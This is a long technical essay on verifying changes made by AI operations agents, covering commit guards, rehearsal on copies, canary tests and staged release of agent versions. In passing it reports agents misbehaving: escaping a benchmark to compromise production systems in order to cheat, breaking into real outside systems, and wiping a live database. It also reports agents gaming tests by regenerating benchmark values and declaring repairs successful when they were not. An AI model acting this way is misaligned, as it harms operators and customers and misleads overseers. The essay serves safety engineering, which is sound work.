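The alternative is to send a copy of each real request to the duplicate and discard its responses, which Google calls *teeing*. The requests are realistic, but the two systems can affect each other through anything they share. If they share a cache, the duplicate can read data that production's requests have already cached, which makes it appear faster than it is. Sharing a database would be worse, because each copied order could create a second order. Complete separation prevents these problems, but the duplicate's data gradually diverges from production's from the first write onwards.

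### What changes between rehearsal and execution

Even a perfect copy is out of date as soon as production changes. If the agent takes a snapshot at 3:00 and the engineer approves the repair at 3:12, a colleague may have attached the "unused" volume to a machine in between. The agent should therefore use a commit guard, which checks the relevant state at the moment of the action.

Li and colleagues are building such checks into CloudWeaver, a layer between agents and the cloud provider. It keeps a map of resources and their dependencies and tests each request against it. Just before sending a request, CloudWeaver checks it again, locks the affected resources and reserves any quota the request needs. This prevents one agent from deleting a network while another is creating a machine in it. The locks apply only to requests sent through CloudWeaver.

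It is less obvious which changes should stop an action. Suppose an agent wants to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. If someone then adds an audit note, the promotion is still safe, but if the snapshot fails a later validation, it isn't. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, represented in a PostgreSQL database. After the agent read the state but before it wrote to it, a second program made either a harmful or a harmless change.

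| Guard | Blocks the action if | Harmless changes that caused a block | Unsafe writes | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Global epoch | Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Version | The resource the agent read has changed | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Predicate | A stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all 3,520 trials per guard. Safe completions include trials where the other program had already achieved the goal.

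The predicate guard scored perfectly on harmless changes by definition, because Zheng and colleagues called a change harmless if the stated conditions still held. The more useful finding is that the cruder guards interrupt agents over harmless changes. On a busy system, a version guard would often make an agent start again for this reason, and the agent's owners might be tempted to turn the guard off.

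A predicate guard protects only against hazards its designers anticipated. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside the stated conditions, and the guard missed all five. In one, the agent deletes a file just after another job has started to refer to it. The version guard missed this too, because the reference is stored in a different table and the file's own record hasn't changed. Making the deletion command search for references prevented the error when the reference already existed, but when the deletion overlapped with the creation of the reference, it was unsafe in all 100 trials. Requiring both programs to take the same lock first eliminated the error and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The delay is negligible, but every program that can create a reference has to use the lock.

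The guard also shouldn't rely on the agent to remember which version it read. When the agent supplied the version number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models gave the wrong number and it happened to match the new version. There were no unsafe writes when the surrounding software recorded the number. The 4.9% figure comes from three small models, the worst of which misstated the version in 43.7% of its proposals. Stronger models would presumably make this mistake less often, but recording the number in software adds almost no overhead.

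The information an agent gets after a block also affects whether it retries the unsafe action. The models tried it again in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the state. They did so in 1.6% of cases when the message included the failed condition and its current value.

Many cloud requests can't include a condition, so the agent has to check first and act afterwards. In the database, checking first was as bad as having no guard when the researchers forced a change between the two steps. But when changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe. So a check a few milliseconds before the action is well worth making, but one made before a twelve-minute wait for approval protects much less.

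### Why a passed rehearsal is not proof

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, argue that no test before deployment can guarantee acceptable behaviour afterwards. They describe development as a loop in which an agent revises an implementation *P* until an evaluator *E* accepts it:

*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass

Here *R* is the written requirements and *M* is a model of the environment. *R* only approximates what people want, and *M* only approximates the real world. A formal proof can establish that *P* meets *R* in every situation that *M* allows, but it doesn't cover situations that *M* leaves out. In an open and changing world, nobody can show that *M* omits nothing relevant, because that would require listing every condition that could affect the outcome, including future ones.

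The argument concerns software that agents write, but it also applies to repairs. Here the copy is *M*, and the requirement that "orders succeed again" is *R*. Even if the copy is perfect, a repair could meet that requirement by switching off fraud checks, because nobody wrote down that the checks should stay on.

Repeated attempts make both gaps more dangerous. In one case that Krentsel and colleagues cite, an agent that had to speed up a data storage program made it six times as fast and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. Similarly, an agent that tries 30 repairs on an emulator before one passes may have found a repair that works only because the emulator doesn't check authorisation. A team should consider the number of failed attempts when deciding how much to trust a success.

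Krentsel and colleagues recommend a second, outer loop, in which people use evidence from deployment to correct the requirements, the model or the evaluator. For a one-off change, that evidence comes after the change has been made. It improves the next rehearsal, but the current change still needs some other protection.

### When the test environment was not separate

A rehearsal is safe only if the agent really is working on a copy. In July 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, had wiped the live database of a personal web project. The developer's account, retold in a Russian news article, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), appears to be the only evidence.

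The agent had direct access to the database and permission to run commands. It used a tool called Prisma to run a command that compares database structures. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database, which Prisma empties and rebuilds, and the agent gave it the address of the live database. Prisma reset all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared entirely because they weren't in the outdated files it rebuilt from. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources. A reviewer could easily have approved this command, since its name suggests that it only compares.

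Isolation can also fail in environments built for testing. Krentsel and colleagues mention agents that escaped from a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026, reached the internet and compromised production systems to try to cheat on the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real.

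Telling an agent that it is working on a copy can make an accidental change to production worse, because the agent has less reason to be careful. The network and the credentials have to keep the copy separate from production. An agent that rehearses with a password valid only for the copy can't damage production by typing the wrong address. It should receive the production password only after the rehearsal, if at all.

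### Rehearsing the shop's repairs

The shop gains little from rehearsing the restart of one copy of the order service. Restarting a snapshot could show whether a restart clears the temporary files, but restarting one of the 20 real copies shows this faster.

The logging change is much better suited to a trial on a copy. The agent can start a duplicate of the service with its own disk, send it ten minutes of copied traffic with payments disabled, and measure how much less the duplicate writes to its logs. Before the agent changes the real setting, a commit guard should check that the storage quota is still exhausted and that the setting still has the value the agent read. If a colleague has already changed the setting, the agent should stop and reassess.

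Deleting the volume would pass almost any rehearsal. The copy would keep taking orders without the volume, because only the Sunday accounting job needs it. A rehearsal would catch the mistake only if the copy included the accounting system and somebody ran the weekly jobs there. A commit guard that checks whether any machine is using the volume would also allow the deletion, for the same reason. The guard would have to check a list of everything that depends on the volume, and that would work only if the accounting team had added its job to the list.

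Resending the payments is hardest to rehearse, because the shop's own data doesn't show whether the payment company took the money. A branch of the shop's database lists every delayed payment as failed either way. Payment companies commonly offer a test service, which can confirm that the script sends well-formed requests but has no record of tonight's customers. Sending the requests to the real company, even from a copy of the shop, would really charge the customers.

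The reviewed script checks each order with the payment company before retrying the payment, but the original request may still go through between the check and the retry. The payment company can avoid charging twice if it accepts an idempotency key, a unique label that lets it recognise a repeated request. This works only if the shop's software attached the key to the original request.

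## Why a canary test cannot judge a change made only once

A canary tests a change on real customers rather than rehearsing it on a copy. It works by comparing the changed part of the system with the rest, which takes many observations of both. Only some of the changes an improvising agent makes can produce enough observations for that comparison.

### How the comparison works

In Google's example, a version receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests. The small share protects customers, but it also means the error rate for the whole service is only 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%, which may look like ordinary noise. Google's workbook therefore advises teams to record errors separately for the canary and the control group. The fault then appears as a 20% error rate in the canary and a rate near zero in the control group. Netflix compares its canary cluster with a temporary baseline cluster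 and removes both after the test, according to *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019).

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the shared service, CAS, that Google uses to run these comparisons. CAS evaluates hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. A rollout tool first applies the change to part of a system, then sends CAS a list of the changed processes, a list of unchanged ones and a time range. CAS fetches measurements for both groups, such as the crash rate or the share of failed requests, and runs a statistical test on each pair. If any test fails, CAS returns FAIL, and the rollout tool can stop, roll back or alert a person. In practice, CAS needs at least five minutes of data.

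CAS also learns from earlier changes. If a measurement usually moves when a team updates a particular program, CAS stops counting that movement as a failure. When it has no usable history, it uses the most lenient behaviour possible. That keeps false alarms from holding up routine releases, but it is a poor default for a repair that nobody has made before. CAS also eventually treats an anomaly as normal if someone keeps retrying the change that causes it. Davidovič and Beyer thought this risk would shrink as engineers learned to investigate failures instead of blindly retrying, but an agent that repeats a step until it gets a PASS would bring the risk back.

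### How many observations a verdict needs

Suppose the canary handles 1,000 requests and 20 fail, while the control group handles 19,000 and 95 fail. The error rates are 2% and 0.5%. Nobody knows the true rates, because any finite sample gives only an estimate, and *Annual Interruption Rate as a KPI, its measurement and comparison* (2019), which deals with failures in Microsoft's cloud, recommends a hypothesis test for this reason. The test asks how surprising the gap would be if the change had no effect. In that case both groups would share one error rate, and the best estimate of it is 115 errors in 20,000 requests, or 0.575%. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then

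√(0.00575 × 0.99425 × (1/1,000 + 1/19,000)) ≈ 0.00245

The observed difference is 0.015, so *z*, the difference divided by its standard error, is about 6.1. A harmless change would push *z* above 3 only about once in 700 comparisons, so luck is a very poor explanation for 6.1. The formula assumes that requests fail independently, but one bad machine can make a whole batch fail. That makes the evidence weaker than *z* suggests, though 6.1 is still far above 3.

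With only 50 canary requests and the same error rates, the team would expect one error from a faulty version. A healthy version would produce at least one error about 22% of the time, so a single error would be weak evidence of a fault.

The canary also has to run into the fault in the first place. If a fault affects a share *p* of trials, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent trials is

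1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault affects 1% of trials, a team has a 95% chance of seeing it in 300 trials but only a 1% chance of seeing it in a single trial. After 300 trials without a fault, the team can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, but after only one, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 95%.

A command that has worked many times before can still do harm the next time an agent runs it. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), a study of agents that operate networks, points out that the same command can be helpful or harmful, depending only on the state of the network. An agent that has safely deleted 40 unattached volumes has tested the deletion command 40 times but has learned little about whether anyone needs the 41st volume.

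### One change, many targets

A one-off change can still supply many trials, because *n* counts the requests, machines or records that the change touches. If an agent writes a setting that will be applied only once, but to 500 machines, a team can canary it on a few of them first, as it would any other release.

In April 2022 the software company Atlassian ran a script meant to delete an app from its customers' sites. The script contained the identifiers of whole sites instead, and the deletion interface accepted either kind without a warning. Colleagues who reviewed the script concentrated on which interface it called and how, and did not check the identifiers. In 23 minutes the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. If it had stopped after the first site until someone checked that the site still worked, the other 882 would not have been deleted. Atlassian (2022) later listed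 a staged rollout among the protections such deletions should have.

Agents often write loops like this one. The tool that executes their commands could run the loop on the first few targets and hold back the rest until a check passes, even if the agent didn't think to do this.

### Four conditions

A canary test compares a changed group with an unchanged one, so the target must be divisible. Twenty copies of a service can be split into two groups, but a single firewall rule either exists or doesn't. Whether a target can be divided often depends on how the system is designed. The shop's logging setting is indivisible because all 20 copies read the same value, but if the developers let one copy override it, an agent could try the new value on that copy.

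The harm must also appear before the team reads the result. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that assesses software rollouts in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Most catastrophic faults there appear within an hour of the rollout, so the system quickly analyzes the hour before and the hour after. It also runs a slower analysis over 30 days, because some faults appear much later, in one case more than 32 hours after the deployment. Performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, as Google notes, so a change that passes a canary test at 3 a.m. can still fail at noon.

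The team must be able to restore the exposed part, or a FAIL verdict comes too late to save it. When there are many targets, a trial can be worthwhile even if the team can't restore the exposed one, since losing one site is much better than losing 883. A trial on the only target doesn't have this benefit because there are no others to protect.

Finally, the canary must not affect the control group. The two often share databases, networks and caches. If a faulty canary overloads a shared database, both groups slow down, and the comparison may show no difference. The canary can also affect the control group through a single customer, because its answer to one request may change the customer's next request, which the control group then handles.

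| Action | Divisible? | Does harm show quickly? | Can the shop restore the exposed part? | Is the control group unaffected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one copy | Yes, one of 20 | Usually within minutes | Yes, by starting a fresh copy | Mostly, though all copies share the quota |
| Change the logging setting | Only if one copy can override it | No, if someone needs the missing logs later | Yes, except for logs it never wrote | Yes, if one copy can override it |
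| Delete the volume | No | No, the accounting job runs on Sunday | No, without another copy of the data | There is no control group |
| Resend the payment requests | Yes, one at a time | Only if the shop checks the payment company's records | No, it can only refund | Yes |

The restart passes, but the agent has to interpret the result differently from that of an ordinary release. CAS tests whether the canary is meaningfully *worse* than the control group. During the outage the other 19 copies are failing too, so a restart that achieves nothing would pass. The agent should check whether the restarted copy now accepts orders that the others reject. This check can also mislead, because the copies share a storage quota. If the restart clears enough temporary files, all 20 copies may recover at once, so a successful repair would leave no difference to detect. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026)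 describes a similar difficulty with replacing a machine-learning model because its incoming data has changed. The data keeps changing during the comparison.

The payment requests are harder to judge. Suppose the failure delayed 400 payments and the payment company had already taken the money for 5% of them. If the agent resends ten as a trial without checking whether they went through, there is about a 40% chance of at least one double charge. The shop's logs would record that double charge as a success, so someone has to check the payment company's records for those ten orders before the rest go out. The trial limits the damage to ten customers, but finding no double charges among them is weak evidence that the other 390 payments are safe to resend.

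### Comparing before and after

When the target can't be divided, a team can only compare it before and after the change. Google's workbook calls this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in the measurements. If a team releases on Monday, for example, it may be comparing a weekend with a business day. Azure's customers create more virtual machines on weekdays, and failed requests rise with them whether or not Microsoft has deployed anything. Li, Cheng and colleagues describe another case, in which faults occurred around an operating system update on more than 200 clusters. The faults had begun before the update and were caused by defective firmware.

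*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Meta uses for before-and-after comparisons on a very large scale. The system compares a recent window of data with a long historic baseline, and often uses a third window to check whether a difference lasts. The smallest difference it can reliably detect is proportional to √(*σ*²/*n*), where *σ*² is the variance of the measurements and *n* is their number, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as much data. For a billing service that runs on only 16 servers, Meta uses 14 days of history, a day of new data and another day to check persistence, looking for shifts in processor use as small as half a percentage point. An agent needs far less data to tell whether orders work again, but the same formula limits its ability to detect subtle side effects, and nobody waits two days for data during an outage.

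Brief disturbances, such as server failures, maintenance, load spikes and shifts in traffic, are a more immediate problem. They can last from seconds to hours. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that, because of them, 99.7% of the alarms from a standard method for finding sudden shifts would be false at Meta. That figure comes from searching a huge number of measurements for changes at unknown times. An agent knows when it acted and what it was trying to affect, so a much smaller share of its alarms should be false.

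However, the timing of an agent's actions adds a bias. Agents usually act when an alarm fires, which is when the measurements are unusually bad. If the cause is temporary, the measurements will soon improve whatever the agent does, and the last command before the recovery will appear to have caused it.

Measuring this bias requires running the same incident again with nobody acting. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this by testing agents on demonstration applications with a repeatable schedule of faults. It measured how much customer traffic failed or was slow in each run, as a percentage of the amount in a run without any intervention. Across 18 combinations of an AI method and a language model, the results ranged from 77.4% to 150.5%, and six combinations left users worse off than no action at all. The models were inexpensive ones and each figure averages only three runs,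 so some of the smaller differences are probably noise. But most of these agents could easily have seemed to be helping, since the schedule removed each fault after four to twelve minutes anyway, and a production system has no second run for comparison.

### Improving the comparison

An agent can make a before-and-after comparison more informative by predicting the results before it acts. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the criteria for a canary before deployment, and the same rule works for repairs. Before changing the logging setting, the shop's agent could predict that log writes will fall by at least 80% within a minute, that free space will stop shrinking, and that new orders will succeed within five minutes. Orders might also recover because a temporary disturbance ended, but that would be unlikely to cut log writes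 by 80% in the same minute. Software outside the agent should store the prediction and take the measurements, so that the agent can't change its criteria afterwards.

The prediction has to be about the service itself because, as *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) points out, a completed command doesn't show that the service has recovered. It should also cover what must stay the same. One *InfraBench* task is based on a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its registry entry. Some agents stopped when a status field read "approved", although the outdated entry was still there. Others corrected the entry but made a neighbouring server unreachable. Checking a prediction that the neighbouring server would keep responding would have caught the second error.

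Absolute health limits are useful because they need no control group. Many companies already have such limits as service-level objectives, such as requiring 99.5% of orders to succeed. Absolute limits also work when a measurement is normally zero, a case where Davidovič and Beyer say relative comparisons behave extremely poorly. If the shop normally loses no orders and now loses two an hour, there is no meaningful percentage increase to test, but a limit of zero catches the problem immediately.

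The service should stay within the limits for a while, and preferably through a restart. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,000 trials in which agents tried to repair faults in realistic applications. After each agent finished, the researchers kept traffic running for three minutes, then checked whether the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger. In 756 failed trials, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits. In 782, possibly including some of the same trials, the repair was in place when the agent finished but didn't survive the restart or the next trigger. If the service can tolerate a deliberate restart, restarting it tests the repair a second time.

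Agents should also make one change at a time. If the shop's agent restarts a copy, changes the logging and clears a cache within the same minute, a recovery doesn't show which change worked. Azure can't avoid overlapping changes, because it has more than 300 deployments a day. Gandalf separates their effects by comparing the time from update to fault on each machine. An update reaches different machines at different times, so if faults follow it on hundreds of machines, at many different hours, coincidence is unlikely. A one-off change to a single target doesn't allow this comparison, so the agent has to leave time between its changes instead.

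Leaving a working repair alone seems to help as well. In *Incident-Arena*, agents that carried out every step of the correct repair passed 70% of the time if they then changed nothing else, and 53% if they made further changes. The second group may have had harder cases, but some of its agents clearly spoiled their own work. In 38 trials, for instance, the agent corrected a limit on database connections and later raised it too far.

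If the change is easy to reverse, the agent can undo it, see whether the fault returns, and apply it again. If the system recovers both times the change is applied, that is unlikely to be a coincidence. But this test deliberately brings the fault back, so it makes more sense when the fault is a slow report than when it is failed orders.

These measures can't show what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and a correct prediction doesn't prove that the agent understood the fault. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark of live system failures, agents repaired between 22% and 62% of faults after an incorrect initial diagnosis. Some corrected themselves after a failed attempt, but others recognized a familiar symptom and applied a usual remedy that happened to work. In the shop, reducing the logging may stop the disk from filling up while the error that produced the log lines continues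 and leaves fewer records.

### Harm that appears late

Some changes pass every canary comparison because they do no harm until long afterwards. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) describes an extreme case. In early 2023, Google's staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and left one parameter blank. The tool defaulted to a one-year term, with automatic deletion at the end. The private cloud worked normally until the term ended and Google's system deleted it. UniSuper got no notice because it hadn't requested the deletion. Staff at both organisations worked around the clock for several days to restore the private cloud, partly from backups that the deletion hadn't touched. A canary would have had to run for a year to find this fault, but someone reading the finished configuration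 could have seen an end date that nobody had requested.

Delayed harm also makes it easy to blame the wrong change. In one Azure case, a faulty update deleted an important folder, but nothing failed until a later update tried to use it. Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update. An agent investigating that failure could make the same mistake and roll back the harmless change.

A lost backup is worse still, because the harm depends on a second event. Suppose the shop's agent deletes old backups to free disk space. Orders succeed again and every measurement improves. The loss matters only when a disk fails or somebody deletes the wrong table, perhaps eight months later, and no observation period is certain to include that day. Before deleting anything, the agent should therefore check directly that a newer backup exists and that someone has successfully restored data from it. A waiting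 period before the deletion becomes final would also give the backup's owner time to object, though for the "unused" volume it would have to include a Sunday.

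## Canary testing the agent instead of its changes

An improvising agent may make a particular change only once, but it handles many incidents, so a team can treat the agent version as the release. The team can assign some incidents to the new version and the rest to the old one, much as an ordinary canary test splits customer requests. The incidents handled by the old version provide the control group that a one-off change lacks. This comparison shows how the agent usually performs, but not whether a particular command is safe.

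### What counts as a new version

An agent version is one fixed combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. Changing the instructions, tools or permissions can matter as much as changing the model. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026), a survey of 1,794 studies, cites an experiment in which giving agents access to tools raised their average success rate at repairing the core of a mobile network from 10.9% to 61.1%.

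*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* also counts an agent's lasting memory as part of its configuration. By that definition, the SDO agent, which learns on the job, becomes a new version each time it saves a playbook. The paper advises against letting an agent change itself during a canary, because the team would then be monitoring a different version from the one it had tested. A team could freeze the memory during the canary and release the accumulated lessons together in the next version. It should also fix the exact model, if the provider allows it, since a hosted model can change without anyone on the team editing a file.

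### From candidate to normal use

AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* recommends releasing agents through much the same pipeline as other software. The repository holds the agent's prompts, settings and evaluation tasks along with its code. After the usual unit tests, the pipeline runs the agent on the evaluation tasks and blocks the release if the agent completes too few of them, picks the wrong tools or invents facts too often. A security scan checks whether malicious text can steer the agent and whether its permissions are too broad. A router then sends a small share of the work to the new version, and alarms trigger a rollback within minutes if quality drops. AWS also advises teams to rehearse the rollback, because an untested one may fail.

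*Evidence-Governed Adoption* describes four stages:

- **Candidate.** The team freezes the new version.
- **Audit-passed.** The candidate has done well on fresh tasks that nobody used to build or tune it. It must improve on at least one goal chosen beforehand, stay within a set margin on other abilities, and obey every mandatory rule, such as a limit on permissions.
- **Canary.** The candidate does real work within limits on, for example, its share of tasks, its tools, the data it can reach and the number of calls it may make.
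- **Committed.** The candidate has met the canary criteria and becomes the normal version.

At the audit stage, the team compares the agent's other abilities with those of a fixed reference version, which may be several releases old. If the team compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of one percentage point, the tenth release could be ten points worse than the original even though every release had passed.

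The paper tested these rules only in a statistical simulation. In one setting, an automatic evaluator overstated each candidate's advantage by 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. A procedure that used the evaluator's scores without correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. A procedure that first measured the evaluator's error against a trusted reference accepted none. However, this correction needs a lot of data. In one of the paper's examples, auditing the first candidate takes 84,564 observations for each measure. Although the method is deliberately conservative, an operations team with a few hundred incidents a year can't collect nearly that many.

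### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, an agent receives real incidents and proposes commands but can't run them. Engineers repair the system themselves, and the team later compares the agent's proposals with what the engineers did. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests shadow mode, or a human approval step, for agents that can modify records, because they could do damage even when handling a small share of live work.

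Google runs a similar test on past incidents, according to *AI in SRE*, an account by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues of how the company uses AI to run its services. Every night Google tests its agents on a rolling set of recent incidents, and it uses the results to help decide whether to release a new version. A language model grades the investigation, and fixed rules count the proposed repair as correct only if it exactly matches the recorded answer, including the program and version to roll back. Google collects these answers through its incident tool, which suggests a list of the repairs an engineer has just made for the engineer to confirm or correct.

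Exact matching penalises an agent for proposing a different repair that would also have worked. Shadow mode has a bigger weakness with improvising agents, because it mostly tests their first command. Suppose the agent proposes restarting a copy of the order service, but the engineer changes the logging setting instead. Nobody learns what the restart would have done, and the agent's next proposal responds to the engineer's change. Shadow mode is good for catching an agent that proposes deleting a live database, but much less useful for judging whether a sequence of five commands would have ended well.

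Zhao and colleagues grade evidence about operations agents from E0, for an untested idea, to E4. Shadow mode reaches E3, which in their view shows that people use a system but not that outcomes improve. Only a canary or another comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm reaches E4. Only two of the systems they audited can make changes, and neither had E4 evidence. One was supported by a user study and the other by tests on interactive testbeds.

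### Real tasks, a few at a time

After shadow mode, the team gives the new version a few tasks or only low-risk ones. The team should randomly assign incidents within that group to the old and new versions. If engineers choose, they will probably give the new version the easy cases, which will make it look better than it is.

Comparing a new version of an agent with the old one takes more incidents than many teams have. If the old version fails on 5% of tasks and the new one on 10%, a standard test needs about 430 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AWS presents daily deployment of improvements as a goal for agent teams, but a team with two incidents a day would then replace each version after about two tasks. Its live canary could catch an agent that fails outright. To catch anything less obvious, the team would have to rely on replayed incidents or release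 less often.

### What a run of clean tasks shows

As with faults in a canary, *n* clean tasks in a row have probability (1 − *p*)^*n* if the tasks are independent and *p* is the chance of a harmful change on each. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

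| Clean tasks, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at two tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 41 years |

After 300 clean tasks, the upper bound on the rate of bad changes is still about 1%, or ten in the next 1,000 tasks, although the true rate may well be zero. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. To show that harmful changes occur less than once in 10,000 tasks, the team needs about 30,000 clean tasks. A large cloud company might collect that many in a reasonable time, but a small company can't.

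The bound also assumes that the team tests only one version. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. If the team replaces each version that fails and tests up to ten versions with that same rate, there is about a 40% chance that one of them passes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* therefore requires stronger evidence from each later candidate and doesn't let the team reset the count after a rejection.

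### Why the average doesn't vouch for the next action

A clean record on one kind of task is weak evidence about another. If 290 of the 300 clean tasks were restarts and ten were deletions, the agent has a decent record on restarts, but ten clean deletions leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate for deletions. The next deletion may also depend on a fact that didn't matter in the first ten, such as a job that runs only on Sundays. Starting the canary with low-risk tasks makes this worse, because the team builds up a long record on the tasks it was least worried about.

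Failures also come in groups. One broken network can set off 25 alarms, and an agent that has understood the first will probably handle the other 24 correctly. If 300 clean tasks came from 12 such incidents, the team has closer to 12 independent observations, and the bound is 22%. An outdated wiki page can likewise mislead the agent every time it consults the page during an incident. An engineer who knows the page is wrong can warn colleagues, but every running copy of an agent version makes the same mistake until someone corrects the page.

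Rare failures can cause most of the loss. Suppose each repair saves the shop $300, but one in 1,000 destroys data worth $1 million. The agent succeeds 99.9% of the time, yet over 1,000 repairs the shop can expect to save about $300,000 and lose $1 million. An average success score doesn't reflect the size of that loss, so *Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends separate hard limits or measures for rare catastrophes.

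When a canary fails, returning to the old agent version stops the new one from doing further harm but leaves its changes in place. In an ordinary rollback, stopping the faulty program also stops most of its effects, but switching agent versions doesn't restore a deleted volume. The team may also discover the damage days after a task appeared to succeed, by which time they may have adopted the new version because of that result.

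### What tests and operators have found

*SREGym* tested three agents on 90 problems in live copies of demonstration applications. The problems range from a wrong network port to disk errors and overloads that persist after their cause has gone. Each agent attempted every problem three times and submitted a diagnosis and a repair. A language model graded the diagnosis against a checklist, and it agreed with a human expert in 95 of 100 sampled cases. Programs checked whether the system had really recovered. This check matters because, in an earlier benchmark, a simple loop of restarts could pass eight of 18 repair problems by clearing the alarm without fixing the defect. A team that counts cleared alarms as successes could therefore promote an agent that does little more than trigger restarts.

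Depending on the combination of agent and model, the agents repaired 40.4% to 78.5% of the faults. They both found the correct cause and repaired the fault in 26.7% to 60.7% of runs. Adding brief, unrelated disturbances like those in a real production system lowered the diagnosis rate for every combination.

The results also depended heavily on the kind of problem. Anthropic's Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 60.8% of runs on problems taken from older benchmarks, but in only 28.2% on kinds of failure new to *SREGym*. OpenAI's Codex fell from 57.8% to 15.4%. Claude Code's repair rate barely changed, from 71.6% to 74.4%, while its rate of correct diagnosis fell from 74.5% to 38.5%. A canary that counted only repairs would have missed the drop in diagnosis.

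The new kinds of failure make up only 13 of the 90 problems. The models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the strongest, and newer ones would probably score higher. The scores also can't be used as *p* in the formula above, because a failure in *SREGym* means that the fault remained, and an agent can leave a fault in place without making anything worse.

Production figures look better but are harder to interpret. Balasubramanian describes four agent systems that companies report using in production:

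| System | Where and for how long | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| KRCA | Kuaishou, more than six months | Named the faulty service correctly in 88% of cases and cut diagnosis time by 77.3% |
| XiHe | A global cloud network, 12 months | 94.6% accuracy; assisted with over 3,000 incidents and cut the time to find a cause by 25.8% |
| OncallX | A video service, two months | Responded in 21 seconds on average |
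| DualLane | Alibaba Cloud, over a year | 96.5% accuracy in offline tests and 7.1% "agent-induced errors" |

DualLane's 7.1% is the only figure in the table that looks like the error rate of an agent at work, but Balasubramanian calls it both "agent-induced errors" and "agent error rate" and doesn't say what it is a percentage of. If it is a share of all requests, the agent makes a mistake in about one request in 14. If it is the share of all errors that came from the agent, and production accuracy matches the offline 96.5%, the agent causes an error in only about one request in 400. In either case, an error could be a wrong answer to an engineer's question or a harmful command, so the shop can't use the figure to work out how often an agent damages a system.

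The KRCA and XiHe results are about finding causes, and the OncallX figure is about speed. A wrong command can do more harm than a wrong diagnosis, because it can delete data rather than just waste an engineer's time. Balasubramanian took the figures from abstracts, with a language model's help, and warns that every production report comes from the operator that built the agent. Nobody has independently replicated these results, and there is no common benchmark for comparing them. Companies also have little reason to publish results about an agent they had to switch off. The reports are good evidence that agents can speed up diagnosis in large companies, but they provide very little evidence about whether improvised changes are safe.

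### Autonomy for one kind of action at a time

Since an overall success rate is weak evidence of how well an agent performs a particular action, a team can grant autonomy separately for each kind of action. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels for Google's agents, from L0, where people do everything, to L4. At L2, the agent acts after a person approves. At L3, it acts alone in well-defined scenarios. At L4, it improvises, devising whole sequences of actions for incidents that no simple playbook covers and adapting them as it goes. Google requires high precision and strong safety controls before an agent moves from L2 to L3. One agent could therefore restart services at L3 while still needing approval for every deletion.

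The record should count everything the agent proposed, including what engineers rejected. Suppose it proposed 300 restarts under L2 and engineers rejected six harmful ones. The 294 restarts that ran caused no problems, but the agent's own failure rate was 2%, and engineers won't be reading its requests at L3. Approvals are also weak evidence of quality if engineers gave them by reflex, in which case the team has to judge each action by what happened afterwards.

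The team also has to decide how narrowly to define a kind of action. In Google's example, directing traffic away from a group of machines may be low-risk on a normal day but high-risk when a region is at its busiest. Similarly, a hundred restarts at 3 a.m. don't show that a restart is safe during the shop's biggest sale. Separate records for quiet and busy hours would be more accurate, but each would grow more slowly. Google partly avoids this problem by assessing the risk of each action just before it runs, accounting for other deployments, active incidents and the time of day.

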